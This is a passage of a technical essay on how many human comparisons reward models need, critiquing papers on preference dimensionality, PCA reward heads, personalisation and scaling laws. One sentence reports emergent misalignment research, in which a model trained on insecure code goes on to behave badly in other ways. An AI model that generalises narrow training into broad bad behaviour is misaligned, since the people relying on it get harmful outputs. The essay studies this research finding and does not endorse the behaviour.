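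If people differ along only a few directions, that mainly reduces the number of comparisons needed from each new user. A developer who knows those directions needs only enough comparisons to place the user along them. Having few directions barely affects how many comparisons it takes to learn what everyone has in common.

Pooling everyone's comparisons can also hide what people care about. If half of users want long answers and the other half want short ones just as strongly, their preferences cancel out on average. A reward model for the whole group would then give length no weight, even though every user cares about it.

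### The bottleneck argument

The post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that the values driving an individual's behaviour are learnable only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels, which allowed small genetic changes to alter behaviour locally. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is encouraging, since lossy compression would produce it.

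The numbers come from a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features. With probability at least 1 − η, the learned policy's total reward comes within ε of the expert's if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

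m ≥ 2k ln(2k/η)/(ε²(1 − γ)²).

γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. The post sets ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, which gives the following numbers of demonstrations.

| Discount γ | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed", and that a bottleneck could reduce the number by a factor of about 200. (With these settings the factor is 177.)

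However, the theorem only shows how many demonstrations are sufficient. Fewer might also work, so the words "at least" don't follow from it.

Much of the 21 billion also comes from a very strict accuracy requirement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can reach 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and ε applies to this total. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but it is 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would be ε = 10, which would lower the bound to about 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features and 12,000 for 10 features.

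Even the factor of 177 depends on how one measures errors. The learner estimates the expert's average total for each feature, and the bound requires the combined Euclidean error of these estimates to be at most ε/2. Each estimate must then be accurate to within ε/(2√k), which introduces the factor k. But if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the rewards bounded, an error of ε/2 in every feature total changes the total reward by at most ε/2, so dividing by √k is unnecessary. Then 2 ln(2k/η)/(ε²(1 − γ)²) demonstrations are enough to match the expert, ignoring computation. With the post's settings, this is 12 million for 10 features and 21 million for 1,000, so the bottleneck reduces the number needed by less than half.

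The theorem is also a poor match for reward modelling. It assumes that the learner already knows the features, so it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding them. It guarantees only performance, and Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. It also concerns demonstrations over many steps, whereas a comparison involves two finished responses. With d known features and the approximation above, a model trained on n comparisons has an error of about 2d/n on new ones. Reaching 10% error therefore takes about 200 comparisons for 10 features and 20,000 for 1,000. This is still a hundredfold difference, but 20,000 comparisons is an ordinary size for a preference dataset.

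The post proposes testing whether values have about ten dimensions by checking whether predictions of people's choices show diminishing returns after roughly 150 comparisons. That result would be evidence against a slow power law, but ten strong directions accompanied by weak ones would produce the same pattern.

### One direction for goodness

One commenter supported the post by citing research on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in many other ways. One or a few directions in the model's internal state often control this behaviour. The commenter inferred that a very small subspace underlies a model's understanding of morality.

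Another commenter replied that a "goodness" direction in a model doesn't make goodness simple. Models probably have only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains an understanding of goodness. The commenter therefore considers the number of such directions the wrong quantity for predicting how many examples a mind needs to learn about goodness.

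This seems right for a learner with no prior knowledge, but a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. If people's preferences lie along a direction the model already represents, a few comparisons could be enough to find it. The number of labels needed then depends on how far people's judgements depart from the model's existing representation of goodness, and we can't infer that from the existence of a single direction.

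The first commenter then guessed that fewer than ten principal components would explain about 95% of the variation in people's judgments of how good actions are. Even if that is correct, the remaining 5% is 500 times hazard disclosure's share in the running example. The post's author agreed that each dimension could have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

Brains need a strong bias towards simple solutions to learn anything, so the genetic bottleneck in evolution may not be what makes values simple. Even simple reward signals in the brain stem could produce complicated values, since what people come to value also depends on a lifetime of detailed experience.

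There is some evidence that reward models represent different virtues in similar ways. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, such as safety or confidence. From these pairs they found a direction for each of eleven concepts in the features of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.54, whereas five independent and equally strong directions would have an effective rank of 5. All eleven concepts together had an effective rank of 3.48.

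These directions partly reflect whichever model wrote the examples. When Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples for six of the concepts, the cosine between the two models' directions for the same concept averaged only 0.67, and for repetition it was negative. If the overlap is real, though, a reward model could learn about safety and values together from few labels but would be late to learn about cases where people want one without the other.

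### Principal components of preference data

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions of preference in 550,000 comparisons, a mixture of human and GPT judgements. For each comparison, they subtracted the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one. They then computed the principal components of these differences and used each component as a reward head.

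The components are close to the eigenfunctions of the linear kernel on pairs. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so people's choices affect the covariance matrix only through the average of z, which the method subtracts. The components therefore mostly describe how responses differ. To find out which of these differences people care about, Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 components on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, and on a set of comparisons covering attributes such as humour. The table compares the best component for each attribute with an ordinary reward head trained on the same data. Component numbers, in brackets, start at 0.

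| Attribute | Gemma-2B, trained head | Gemma-2B, best component | Llama-3-8B, trained head | Llama-3-8B, best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 73.3% | 73.5% (0) | 86.2% | 86.9% (0) |
| Reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% (32) | 91.2% | 92.3% (0) |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% (34) | 94.0% | 96.4% (0) |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% (9, 26) | 71.9% | 89.9% (10) |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% (9) | 89.3% | 95.2% (7, 37) |

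The top component does best overall in both models, as one would expect if much of the power lies on the leading pattern. Humour and user-friendliness do best on later components, between about 7 and 37, where the responses vary less. The evidence is mixed for reasoning and scientific rigour, which do best on late components in the smaller model but on the top one in the larger model. Both models processed the same text, so this difference also illustrates how the spectrum of a preference depends on the kernel.

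Picking the best of 100 components inflates the scores somewhat. Some attributes have only a little over 80 test examples, and on 80 examples the best of 100 components with random outputs would score about 65% if each could also be reversed. Luck can't explain 96% on humour, but it could easily decide whether component 9 or component 26 scores highest.

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why a learned preference should line up with a principal component, and it contains an error. They maximise the average of log σ(w · z) minus a ridge penalty ρ‖w‖², whose gradient is

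E[(1 − σ(w · z))z] − 2ρw.

For small t they approximate 1 − σ(t) by 1/2 + ct, without giving the value of c. They also centre the differences so that z averages to zero, which removes the 1/2. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

Σw = (2ρ/c)w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. This looks like the equation for an eigenvector. But the slope of 1 − σ(t) at zero is −1/4, so the equation is really Σw = −8ρw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the only solution is w = 0.

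Centring causes the problem because, to this order of approximation, only the average of z depends on which responses people preferred, and centring sets it to zero. If m is that average and Σ now stands for the average of zzᵀ, the solution without centring is w = 2(Σ + 8ρI)⁻¹m. This is ordinary ridge regression, and w can point in any direction, depending on m. Requiring w to have length 1 doesn't fix the argument either, because with centred differences the approximate objective is then highest along the component with the least variance.

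The support for the link is therefore empirical, and a control experiment weakens it. Luo and colleagues combined 100 heads using five examples of each attribute. With the smaller model, average accuracy was 90.0% for principal components, 84.8% for random heads, and 71.4% for the single trained head. Most of the gain over the trained head came from having many heads and adapting them to each attribute. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the last components contain noise or meaningful subtleties, which is the important question for weak directions.

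*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also found that no reward model ranks high on every dimension of preference. One explanation it offers is that preference data concentrate on some dimensions and underrepresent others. Training methods may also balance multiple dimensions poorly.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives two figures from which we can calculate how much of the variation the leading principal components hold. The researchers had a language model name 10 or 15 dimensions that might matter to people in each of four domains, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas. They then found a direction for each dimension in the 4,096 features of a text-embedding model. The two figures are how much variance the named dimensions cover and how this compares with the variance covered by the same number of principal components.

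| Domain | Number of dimensions | Variance, named dimensions | Variance, top principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15% | 26% |
| Films | 10 | 15% | 31% |
| Wines | 15 | 17% | 32% |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6% | 43% |

More than half of the variance lies beyond the top components in every domain, so these kernels have far more than 10 or 15 dimensions. A power law with α = 1 over 4,096 dimensions would put 33% of the variance in the top 10 components and 37% in the top 15, roughly matching the table, but one share per domain isn't enough to establish a power law. Wojtowicz and colleagues also paired options at random within each domain, so their figures include variation between prompts, which cancels out in comparisons.

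A slowly falling spectrum of responses doesn't imply that people care about the tail. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked 450 people to judge moral dilemmas and 449 others to choose films, with 20 choices per person. Models using only the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than models using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did at least about as well as the top ten principal components, even though they cover only about half as much variance. So variance is an imperfect guide to what matters to people. But with 20 choices per person, the study could detect only strong preferences.

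The post about the bottleneck also cites *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) as evidence that a few dimensions are enough. Chaudhury compared a 1-billion-parameter language model with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Copying the tuned model's internal states at a middle layer into the base model made it favour the preferred responses more. Copying only the top four principal components of those states had almost exactly the same effect.

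Chaudhury reports in the text that these four components hold about 15% of the variance, but a table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, it is unsurprising that the components reproduce the effect. Even if 15% is right, the experiment covers one pair of models and 80 examples. It examines where tuning acts inside a model and doesn't measure how many labels the tuning required.

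Eldagla and colleagues provide more direct evidence about weak directions. They split 941 users of a preference dataset into two halves and learned one shared reward direction from each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The direction from one half also predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. The two directions must therefore differ mostly in ways that hardly affect the scores of the sampled responses. The comparisons determine some strong directions well but leave many weak ones uncertain. This experiment cannot show whether people care about the weak directions, but two reward models that seem interchangeable on these data could score other kinds of responses differently.

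### How people differ from one another

Several groups have built reward models on the assumption that people differ along only a few directions. They learn a small set of reward features from many people's comparisons, then describe each person by a weight on each feature. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit the weights to a few of the user's comparisons by logistic regression.

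*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains from this approach. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, its model predicted 71.0% of choices from about four comparisons per user, against 62.5% for one model shared by everyone. However, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released code. It formatted each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, and each preferred response as ordinary text, so a model could tell them apart from the formatting alone. Fixing this lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model they had started from. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected the published accuracies.

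Bose and colleagues' other results provide limited evidence about people. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.8%, but its users were simulated mixtures of ten existing reward models, so they could differ along at most nine directions. With 40 real annotators of Reddit summaries, and 150 comparisons from each in the training set, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.5%.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested different numbers of features on PRISM and found little benefit beyond six. The singular values of its table of users and choices also levelled off at about that point, as they would for a low-dimensional population. But the original PRISM participants didn't all judge the same responses, so the paper used language models imitating them to fill in the table. The levelling off may partly reflect how a language model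 varies its role-play. Each new user also supplied only 40 comparisons, which makes it hard to benefit from many more weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested their method on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users who differed in seven attributes, such as whether they wanted long or concise answers. After 15 comparisons per person, the volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). A few dimensions of style therefore capture some real differences between people, but there could be many others that these features don't include.

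*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) simulates preferences whose true number of dimensions is known. Each of its 8,192 possible users likes or dislikes each of 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. The model learned its own features from the simulated choices. With 10 comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices, and with 30 it adapted well. But when tastes varied widely, it needed 32 or more learned features to stay accurate, though 13 would suffice in principle. The number of features that works best in practice can therefore overstate how many ways people differ.

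Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how well performance on the training data carries over to new users. Its main term is the square root of a constant times

(1/m)(A/n + B),

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons per rater, A is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. With a fixed number of raters, the bound doesn't go to zero however many comparisons each of them provides. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is smallest when each one comes from a different rater.

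Eldagla and colleagues looked for differences between real people's preferences and found almost none. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, and fitted both to the Community Alignment dataset, using 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, fitting a personal part to 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and even 50 comparisons didn't improve it. They also found no reliable benefit from personal parts on the PRISM dataset. Their method can detect strong differences, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when they planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data.

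People may differ more than Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest, because the study used fixed features from a reward model trained on people's pooled preferences. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, adapting a head on features learned from pooled comparisons did no better than not adapting, although the users differed greatly. When opposite tastes cancel out, training on pooled comparisons does little to preserve the features on which people disagree. The planted tastes wouldn't reveal this problem, because Eldagla and colleagues planted them in features the model already had.

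Disagreement between people also limits how much a single shared reward can gain from extra dimensions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studied reward models for groups of annotators with different preferences. More detailed features separate more responses, but they also expose more cyclic preferences in the group, which no set of scores can fit. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. So the best shared reward model for a mixed population may have few dimensions even if each person's own preferences have many.

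## Measured learning curves of reward models

Kernel theory predicts that with n noisy labels a reward model's error falls as n^(−s/(1+s)), where s depends on how the target's power is spread over the kernel's patterns. Researchers have published several learning curves for reward models, some covering millions of comparisons, but none seems to come with a measured spectrum. So the curves can show whether error keeps falling as labels accumulate, and on which tests, but not whether it falls at the predicted rate.

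### What a proper test needs

A proper test needs to measure the kernel's spectrum and the target's power on each pattern from the same data, then use both to predict the learning curve's exponent before anyone trains the model.

The spectrum is the easiest to obtain. Developers can compute it from the feature differences between paired responses. If they train the whole network, they need the spectrum of the tangent kernel instead, and the variances of the features may be a poor substitute for it. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) reports that for Gaussian data and inner-product kernels, the kernel's eigenvalues decay with the same exponent as the data's spectrum if that exponent is above 1. The result doesn't extend to slower decay.

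Measuring the target's power is harder. With one common kernel, Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves very well for artificial targets with power on many patterns, but less well for real image tasks. They concluded that errors in the estimated power affect the predictions less for the artificial targets. Human comparisons are noisier than image labels, so this problem is probably worse for reward models. Researchers should also estimate the power from one set of comparisons and measure the learning curve on another, because otherwise the same noise affects both and makes the prediction look better than it is.

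The measured exponent also depends on the choice of error measure. Papers often report the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs, which doesn't go to zero because people's choices are noisy. If rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1 within each prompt, even the true reward has a loss of about 0.54, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Only the excess over 0.54 should follow the predicted power law. Suppose this excess falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the number of labels grows a hundredfold, which is an exponent of 0.5. The raw loss then falls only from 0.64 to 0.55, and a power law fitted to it would have an exponent of about 0.03.

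Finally, the number of labels has to vary separately from the length of training, because large runs often use each comparison once, so more labels also mean more training steps. The exponents for training time and number of labels can differ. For the superconductor data, theory gives 0.09 for training time with fixed features and 0.20 for the number of labels when they are noisy. A clean test would train a separate model on each of several subsets of different sizes, stop each model at its best point, and evaluate all of them on new comparisons from the same source.

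Some published scaling curves vary something other than human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that, given enough data, a reward model's validation loss follows power laws in the number of parameters and in computing power. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (2026) used no human labels and instead built preferences from the beginnings and endings of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text gave steady gains on RewardBench. A rising benchmark score can therefore reflect general competence that a model could have acquired without human labels.

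### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

Wang and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments with human judgements. They took questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each question, they sampled two answers with different net votes and counted the one with the higher net vote as preferred. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs, using each pair once. During training, they measured the loss on twelve test sets from other sources.

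| Kind of test | What the pairs test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Spotting inserted errors, and well-written answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | Code, maths, knowledge and instructions, with checkable answers | No generalisation | Weak gains on two sets, rising loss on some harder ones | Loss falls throughout |
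| Subjective (3 sets) | Choices by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The adversarial results come closest to the theory. Wang and colleagues describe the decline as a power law at every model size. Most of the correct answers in these tests are clear-cut, so the raw loss can fall a long way. A reward with ten equally strong directions would need only about 2,000 comparisons to reach 1% error, so a decline that continues over millions of pairs suggests a long tail of weaker directions. The tests probably exaggerate this tail, because they isolate features that may barely vary among forum answers. Some test pairs differ only in a single inserted mistake, which must be fairly unusual for two StackExchange answers.

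Part of the decline may come from longer training, since 15 million pairs in batches of 10,000 amount to only about 1,500 updates. But a smaller experiment suggests that more labels help even when the number of updates is fixed. Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model for 256 updates at batch sizes from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, and larger batches consistently gave better results.

Results on the objective tests depend heavily on the kernel. All three models were trained on the same votes, but only the largest improved on every objective test. A small model may have no feature that separates correct code from code that merely looks correct. The distinction would then have an eigenvalue close to zero in that model's kernel, and more votes would hardly help.

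Wang and colleagues also provide some evidence about the order in which the models learned. They split held-out forum pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed roughly stable, while the second rose slowly, with the logarithm of the number of pairs. One would expect this if length were a leading pattern that the model learns first and relies on too much until it learns weaker patterns that explain the exceptions. Without a measured spectrum, though, we can't tell whether length came first because its eigenvalue is large or because it predicts so many votes.

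At about 12.6 million pairs, the 72B model's training loss suddenly dropped, and its gradient rose sharply and then subsided. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. A model with a fixed kernel should not behave like this, because its loss is a convex function of its weights. With small steps and fresh data, its gradient can only shrink, apart from noise between batches. The spike therefore suggests that the features changed, training briefly became unstable, or the data changed at that point, but one run is not enough to determine which.

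### Why the subjective tests did not improve

Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective results mainly to style. The reward models' choices depended more on length and formatting than the forum users' votes did, and this dependence tended to weaken with more data and larger models. Some of the people and models that labelled the subjective tests tend to choose long answers, so as a reward model comes to rely less on length, it predicts their choices less accurately.

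To check this, they added measures of length and formatting to the reward model's score and fitted the weights to each test set. This changed the results much more on the test sets from chatbot users and GPT-4 than on the one from trained annotators, who had followed strict guidelines. With the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on two of the three sets. But more training data still didn't lower the loss, so style can be only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of why more data didn't help.

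Noise in the test labels would make improvement hard to see. If the best possible predictor could give the chosen response a probability of only 70% in each pair, its loss would be 0.61, just 0.08 below the loss from guessing. Noise alone would not make the loss rise, but overconfidence could. If a model picks the right response in 70% of pairs and every margin is 0.85 points, its loss is 0.61. Doubling the margins raises the loss to 0.68 without changing which responses the model picks. The style analysis also rescaled the margins to suit each test set, and more data still brought no improvement, so overconfidence might explain the rises but not the lack of progress.

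The training votes could also be noisy. Wang and colleagues scored forum pairs with an existing 72B reward model and set aside the pairs where it disagreed with the votes. A 7B model trained on these pairs got only 16% to 20% of RewardBench right, so reversing all its choices would give 80% to 84%. Training on the pairs where the reward model agreed with the votes gave 84% to 86%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the disagreements are genuine human preferences and not noise. The experiment doesn't establish this, because random votes would produce much the same result. Every pair selected for disagreement would still carry a label opposite to the reward model's ranking, and a model trained on those labels would learn the reverse of that ranking.

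A more convincing explanation is that people who vote on technical answers want something different from people who choose between chatbot replies. More votes bring the model closer to the voters' reward, but they can't remove the difference between that reward and the testers'. The loss can rise when the model learns patterns on which the two groups disagree. On HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled, the loss rose for ratings of verbosity and complexity.

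Results on two benchmarks with AI judges support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt. Arena Hard instructs its judge to value concise answers, and scores on it kept improving as the training data grew to about 10 million forum pairs. Alpaca Eval gives no such instruction, and the 72B model did best on it after training on only 0.6 million pairs.

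The forum votes were still useful as preparation for training on other human labels. The table shows, with the correction for style, how well 72B models predicted chatbot users' choices after fine-tuning on each of three preference sets.

| Fine-tuning set | Without forum training | With forum training |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 100,000 comparisons | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 comparisons | 68.1% | 68.9% |

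The gain is smallest with the largest set, which is expected if forum training improved the kernel and enough labels can partly make up for a worse kernel. The rows don't form a proper learning curve, because the three sets differ in many ways besides size.

### More labels or better labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found an even clearer case of labels that didn't help. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and ran their comparisons on an early version of the dataset with 16 million. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked seed set. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the model, but performance kept improving when they checked the added pairs first.

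Random mistakes can't easily explain this. If 30% of the labels had been flipped at random, each label would still carry about 16% as much information about a close choice, so 12 million of them would be worth almost 2 million clean ones. The seed set came from a collection of only about 80,000 pairs. The unchecked labels were probably wrong in consistent ways, or repeated what the seed model had already learned. Reversing the labels of pairs that had failed the checks, and adding them back, improved the models at every stage, which supports the first explanation.

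Human annotators verified a small set of pairs, and language models labelled many more, given similar human-labelled examples. Liu and colleagues also looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. In one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points.

The improvement also depended on what annotators had to work with. From a seed score of 71.0, the score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response should contain, and to 74.2 under the full protocol, which let them use search engines and language models to check facts and code. The number of comparisons n is therefore an incomplete measure of human input, since the same number of judgements can raise the score several times as much when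 annotators can check what they are judging.

With the curated data, about 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the 16 million) were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open reward model, a 70B model. Language models had supplied or confirmed many of these labels, so 290,000 is not a count of human judgements. The scores are also averages over benchmarks of different kinds, so one can't derive an exponent for the excess error from them.

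### Reward gained by a policy

Developers ultimately care about how much a policy improves, not about prediction error. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how this improvement depends on M, the number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the amount of data in the experiments behind their overoptimization curve but found no clean law for its effect.

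Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows as √min(log M, K), where K, the divergence budget, is the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between the policy and the reference model. Setting K much lower than log M leaves possible gains unused, while setting it much higher risks overoptimization.

The proof assumes a simplified world in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt admits a random fraction p of these responses. Two separate arguments show that the gain is limited.

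The first argument bounds the gain in terms of K. A policy that does not depend on the rewards gains nothing on average. For any t > 0, a policy within divergence K of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second argument bounds the expected gain in terms of M. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are admissible for a given prompt. Because rewards are independent, the data give no information about any other response. The policy therefore cannot do better than picking the best admissible response in the data, which yields an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

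A policy can come close to this limit by learning from comparisons of every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses. This takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking, so the policy can choose the highest-ranked response that the prompt allows. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large M the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Noisy choices don't change the law, because responses can be ranked by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from ranking errors vanishes as M grows. Doubling the gain requires roughly raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The proof assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, and a learner that chooses its own pairs may need fewer comparisons.

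Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from users of a chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained smaller reward models on M of these comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, adding prompts as M grew. They then used each model to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, scored the choices with the 70B model, and recorded the highest average gain across the numbers of candidates tried. They also tested tilting, which favours high-scoring responses by the exponential formula for the ideal policy.

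For each setting, they fitted a + b·f(M) to ten models, using four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, for four of the ten settings. In the noisy settings, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best response | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
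| 0.6B | Noisy | Best response | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best response | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but log M fits almost as well as √log M. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest model's curve slightly better than √log M does. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, a statistical test favoured √log M. The evidence is therefore strong for diminishing returns but fairly weak for the square root.

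A more serious problem is that the theory leaves out generalization to unlabeled responses, which is the purpose of a reward model. It assumes independent rewards, which corresponds to a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are the same response and 0 otherwise. All eigenvalues are then equal, and a label on one response gives no information about any other. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on the new prompts in the experiment, because none of their responses had appeared in a comparison. Aouad and colleagues did not measure p, which they describe as a stylised measure of how much the responses suited to different prompts overlap. If this means that the same kinds of response recur across prompts, then p contains everything that a spectrum is supposed to explain.

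The comparison also left out the formula that kernel theory suggests, a power law that saturates. All four formulas it included grow without limit, but the gain in the experiment has a ceiling because even the 70B model could only pick the best of 8,192 responses. If rewards were normally distributed, the best response would average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model whose scores have a correlation of c with the true reward would gain about c times as much, and c approaches 1 as the prediction error shrinks. The gain should then behave roughly like a − bM^(−s/(1+s)).

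Over the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, such a curve is very hard to distinguish from theirs. At ten points spaced as in their main experiment, a straight line in √log M explains 98.5% of the variance of a curve with exponent 0.2, which corresponds to s = 0.25. For an exponent of 0.1, it explains 99.8%. Their actual fits explain about 95% to 99%.

A larger experiment could distinguish between the two laws. For an increase from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, the √log M law predicts a further gain equal to 59% of the gain between 600 and 300,000, while a saturating power law with exponent 0.2 predicts 24%.

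The experiment may also be easier than learning from people. The labels come from a single language model, so annotators can't disagree, and that model's preferences may be easy for a smaller language model to imitate. The law fitted well even though the 70B model's scores were not normally distributed. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. This suggests that the law is robust, but also that its good fit depends little on the assumptions behind the proof.

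### The number of distinct values

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, studied how many more examples a model needs when it has to learn many values at once. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

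They assume K values (this K has nothing to do with the divergence budget). Each value has two clusters of prompts, such as statements that a risk-averse person would endorse and statements that such a person would reject. The clusters for different values lie along perpendicular directions in the model's final internal state, on top of a component that all of them share. Training changes only the last layer, stops early, and uses Q examples from each cluster. Under further conditions, the error on new examples is, with high probability, at most

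2KQ²e^(−Q/45).

Bringing this bound down to about 5% takes roughly 880 examples per cluster (17,600 in total) for ten values, and about 1,110 per cluster (2.2 million in total) for 1,000 values. The number per value grows only with the logarithm of K, the number of values, so the total grows slightly faster than K. Kernel theory gives a similar result. Values that are equally common and perpendicular have equal eigenvalues, and a label about one doesn't help with another, so the total has to grow at least in proportion to K.

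These numbers are only sufficient, and they are very loose. The theorem requires clusters so tight that a typical example lies within 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the centres of the endorsed and rejected statements are 2 apart. One labelled example from each cluster would be enough to classify almost any new example by similarity. The theorem also assumes that cluster width shrinks as 1/√Q, which produces the factor e^(−Q/45). Im and Li's appendix gives a more general bound, which grows with the number of examples if the width is fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how error falls with more data from one fixed distribution.

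Im and Li tested the theory on statements that express different "personas", meaning personality traits or beliefs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at a time. With more personas, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses grew more slowly, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model. After full fine-tuning, a linear fit to the number of personas explained 95% to 99% of the variation in test error for three language models.

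But these comparisons hold the number of training steps fixed. In Im and Li's formula for training speed, the gap grows at a rate proportional to 1/K because each value contributes 1/K of every update. Under this formula, a model trained on more values makes less progress in the same number of steps, and longer training might remove the difference. The tests don't measure how many examples per value a fully trained model needs, so they don't confirm the logarithm.

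The assumption that values are perpendicular has some support. Im and Li found that the average similarity between different personas in Llama-3.1-8B was close to zero after they subtracted the shared component. But when values overlap, as "safety" and "values" did in the reward model Eldagla and colleagues studied, the total can grow more slowly than K.

Equal shares are a stronger assumption than perpendicular directions. In real preference data, some values come up very often and others, such as hazard disclosure, may hardly come up, so the rarest value's share can affect the total far more than K does.

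## When what people value lies in low-eigenvalue directions

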